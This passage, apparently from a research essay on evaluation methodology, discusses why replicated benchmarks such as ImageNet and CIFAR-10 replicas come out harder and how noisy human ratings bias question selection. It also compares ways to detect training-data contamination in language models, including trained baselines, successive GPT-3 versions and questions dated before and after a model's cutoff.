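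For CIFAR-10, the team matched content instead of ratings, keeping the same mix of keywords within each class. For instance, the most common keyword for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber". Two of the researchers chose and checked the images themselves.

Models did worse on the new images, although these were almost impossible to tell from the old ones. The best neural network that the team trained to separate the two sets was right 53.1% of the time, about the same as BERT on the TruthfulQA replica. **Two sets can be nearly indistinguishable and still differ in difficulty by several points.**

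People may not notice such a difference either. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models, about 5% of each set. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new images are harder only for models, but they call the study preliminary. It covered only that 5% of the images, and each student's score on the new ones had a 95% interval at least 15 points wide.

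### How a noisy rating makes a replica harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to chance errors in the ratings. Ratings from ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would accept an image. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the errors still bias which images are selected.

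Suppose, for example, that 80% of people can solve an easy question and 40% can solve a hard one. In the original benchmark, 90% of the questions are easy, but only 30% of the candidate questions for the replica are. Researchers give each question to five people, then choose candidates so that the results match the original's.

An easy question has a 41% chance of being solved by exactly four of the five people, and a hard question has an 8% chance. Hard questions are rare in the original, so 98% of its questions with this result are easy. They are common among the candidates, so only 70% of the candidates with this result are easy, and the other 30% are hard questions that happened to go to people who could solve them. When the researchers match an original question with a candidate because four of five people solved each, they often replace an easy question with a hard one.

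The table shows the effect over all possible results, and how it shrinks if 20 people try each question.

| | Original | Candidates | Replica, 5 people | Replica, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of easy questions | 90% | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| True average solve rate | 76% | 52% | 64% | 74% |

With five people per question, the replica is 12 points harder than the original. The researchers can't see this in their own data because they chose the replica's questions to make the measured averages match, at 76% for both sets. They would have to test a new group of people to find that the replica's true average is 64%.

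Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simplified case in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a common family of curves for values between 0 and 1. If the candidates have parameters α and β, the original has α + 1 and β, and n workers rate each image, then

**replica = n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidates**

The replica's distribution is a blend of the original's, which the researchers wanted, and the candidates', which they started with. If α and β are both 2, the blend is 71% original and 29% candidates with ten workers. With forty workers, the original's share rises to 91%, but no finite number of workers completely removes the bias toward the candidates.

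### How much of the ImageNet drop the ratings explain

To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the team had screened its workers more carefully. But the average for the new images, which had been 2 points higher than for the originals, was now 4.5 points lower.

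The team then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had truly matched the original's selection frequencies. The average drop was 11.7 points (±1.0) before any correction and 5.7 points using the 40 ratings directly. Because even 40 ratings contain some noise, the team also tried two statistical corrections, which gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 points. Their main estimate is 3.6 points (±1.5), so about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the noisy matching.

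The bias also shows up in the ratings that Recht and colleagues had collected, so it isn't just a result of the new workers judging differently from the old ones. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if their explanation is right. They also matched images on five workers' ratings and checked the result against the remaining workers' ratings. The first group's ratings were 2 to 3 points too high.

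It isn't clear what caused the remaining 3.6 points. Models may have overfitted to the old test, or the images may differ in ways that selection frequency doesn't measure. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the original images had passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. An image that both groups of workers accepted is probably clearer than one that only the later group accepted.

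The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument that the better models lost less accuracy and so had probably not overfitted. Before the correction, each extra point of accuracy on the original benchmark went with 1.13 extra points on the new images. Afterward, it went with 1.01 (±0.09), so the better models may not have lost less accuracy than the others.

The same bias can arise when researchers use an old model to choose questions, as Haimes and colleagues did with Davinci-002 in their pilot. The model got some answers right or wrong by chance, so its score on the questions they kept was no longer a fair measure of their difficulty. In both cases, researchers can avoid the bias by choosing questions with one set of answers and checking them with another. Timed tests of people on the finished sets, like the one for GSM1k, also avoid it if nobody uses the results to pick questions.

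Unlike pre-release models, human ratings are available for any benchmark, however old, and cover questions that every old model would fail. Researchers can also collect them while writing the replica to see which questions are too hard.

Unlike the ratings, a pre-release model measures difficulty for models, including causes that nobody thought to rate. For ImageNet, a rough equivalent is Fisher vectors, an older method that neural networks replaced. It scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones. The method learned from ImageNet's training images, so it isn't a true pre-release model, but the later tuning of neural networks can't explain its 11-point drop. The drop was a better warning than the ratings, which had made the new images look slightly easier.

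### A trained baseline as a measure of difficulty

Another option is to train a simple system on each dataset and use its accuracy to measure difficulty. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used such baselines when they compared unrelated datasets of different ages to test whether language models do better on tasks that were already public when developers collected the training data. They use "task contamination" to mean that the training data contains worked examples of the task, even if the test questions never leaked.

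One study tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. It checked whether each model beat the majority baseline on each dataset, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on datasets released before the model's training data ended. In 51 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was released after the training data ended and the model could not produce examples of the task. The model clearly beat the baseline in only one of those pairs.

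Newer datasets might be harder than older ones. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K. They then measured the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on the remaining datasets. Accuracy had almost no relation to a dataset's release year (R² = 0.001), so they concluded that the tasks had not become harder.

However, this is weak evidence because there are only 16 datasets. The 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate trend towards harder tasks could easily have gone unnoticed.

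The baseline can also miss how hard it is for a prompted model to give answers in the right form, which can greatly affect the model's score. Fine-tuning teaches a system which answers are allowed and how to write them, while a prompted model has to work this out from the instructions. LLaMA-7B scored 2.2% on a 2021 dataset about the sentiment of news articles, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 50.7%. With a few solved examples in the prompt, it scored 48.3%, so the low score must have come largely from the form of its answers. A fine-tuned baseline would not have had this problem, so it couldn't have shown that the task was hard for a prompted model.

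Li and Flanigan also compare successive versions of GPT-3 on the same datasets, which holds difficulty constant more directly. The training data of text-davinci-001 ends in October 2019 and that of text-davinci-002 in June 2021. They report that the newer version did better on datasets from before 2021 and worse on later ones, and they see this as a sign of contamination. Their published scores give these averages, in percent:

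| Model | Prompt | Older datasets | Newer datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | No examples | 60.7 | 46.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | No examples | 72.0 | 40.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | A few examples | 70.1 | 47.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | A few examples | 78.4 | 53.4 |

The pattern holds only when the prompt contains no examples. With a few examples, the newer version improved on both groups, by 8 points on the older datasets and nearly 6 on the newer ones. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the model's ability to do the older tasks without being shown how. It could have learned this from examples in its training data, which would be task contamination, but the scores don't show that it memorized any answers.

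Li and Flanigan say that comparing datasets by date is likely to catch contamination but also to raise false alarms, and they supplement this comparison with other tests, such as searching the training data.

Researchers could train one small system on neutral data and test it on both the original benchmark and the replica. They would know what it had learned from, and it could score well above the floor where a pre-release model can't. But its training may remove the obstacles that make one set harder for a prompted model. A pre-release model is prompted the same way as the new model, so a confusing format in the replica would lower its score too, provided it could do the task at all.

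### Questions dated before and after the cutoff

Instead of building a replica, some researchers compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff. They interpret lower accuracy on the later questions as a sign that the model had seen the earlier ones. Several models showed such a drop on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labeled with their release dates.

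The later questions serve as the replica, so the comparison assumes that questions stay equally hard over time. A model also can't know about news after its cutoff, so its accuracy on later news questions will fall even if no test question has leaked.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the result also depends on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 problems. They tested eight models whose cutoffs fell within that period. Accuracy rose after the cutoffs by an average of 2.2 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8), although it should have dropped if exposure to the papers had helped.

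The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff for all three models tested, by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points. Each of these drops could be due to chance, because the margin of error with 2,000 blanks is at least 4 points. On papers from an earlier study, three other models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Rewording existing questions had a similar effect. When o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. The team also rewrote multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia but kept the answer options the same. The table gives the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points.

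| Model | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |

The rewording shifted all three results upwards by 2 to 4 points, but GPT-4o mini still did clearly worse on later events.

Zhang and colleagues think that rewriting makes it harder for a model to recall the source. To test this, they took 40 papers known to be in the training data of an Olmo 2 model. For each question, they ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, a method for estimating which training documents most affected an answer. The source paper came first 77.5% of the time for the fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the problems written by o4-mini. As Zhang and colleagues stress, the absence of a drop therefore doesn't show that a model is free of contamination.

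But recall can't explain why accuracy rose after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues call the rise puzzling and suggest that recent preprints may include more trivial results, which make easier questions. If so, the drop in difficulty could also have hidden a real effect of exposure.

Changes over time can also mislead contamination detectors. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection. They note that a detector that seems to recognise old Wikipedia articles as training data may only be picking up that the articles are about older events.

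Unlike using a pre-release model, comparing by date requires neither an old model nor a replica. Researchers can also repeat it for each new model as long as people keep publishing suitable questions. If several models have different cutoffs and each model's score drops at its own cutoff, a general change in difficulty is an unlikely cause.

A pre-release model can show whether difficulty has changed, which the dates alone can't. None of the eight models in *Test of Time* had a cutoff before May 2023, the date of the earliest questions. A model with an earlier cutoff would not have been trained on any of the papers, so if its accuracy had also risen across the two years of questions, the later ones were probably easier.

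Researchers can get part of this benefit from two recent models with different cutoffs. The training data of o3-mini ends in October 2023 and that of o4-mini in June 2024. For questions from the months in between, o3-mini is a pre-release model and o4-mini is not. Suppose o4-mini leads by 8 points on those questions and by 5 points on questions from after June 2024, which neither model could have seen. The extra 3 points would be an estimate of how much exposure raised o4-mini's score. This estimate is right only if any change in difficulty between the two periods affected both models' scores by the same number of points. The subtraction G(new) − G(old) relies on the same assumption.
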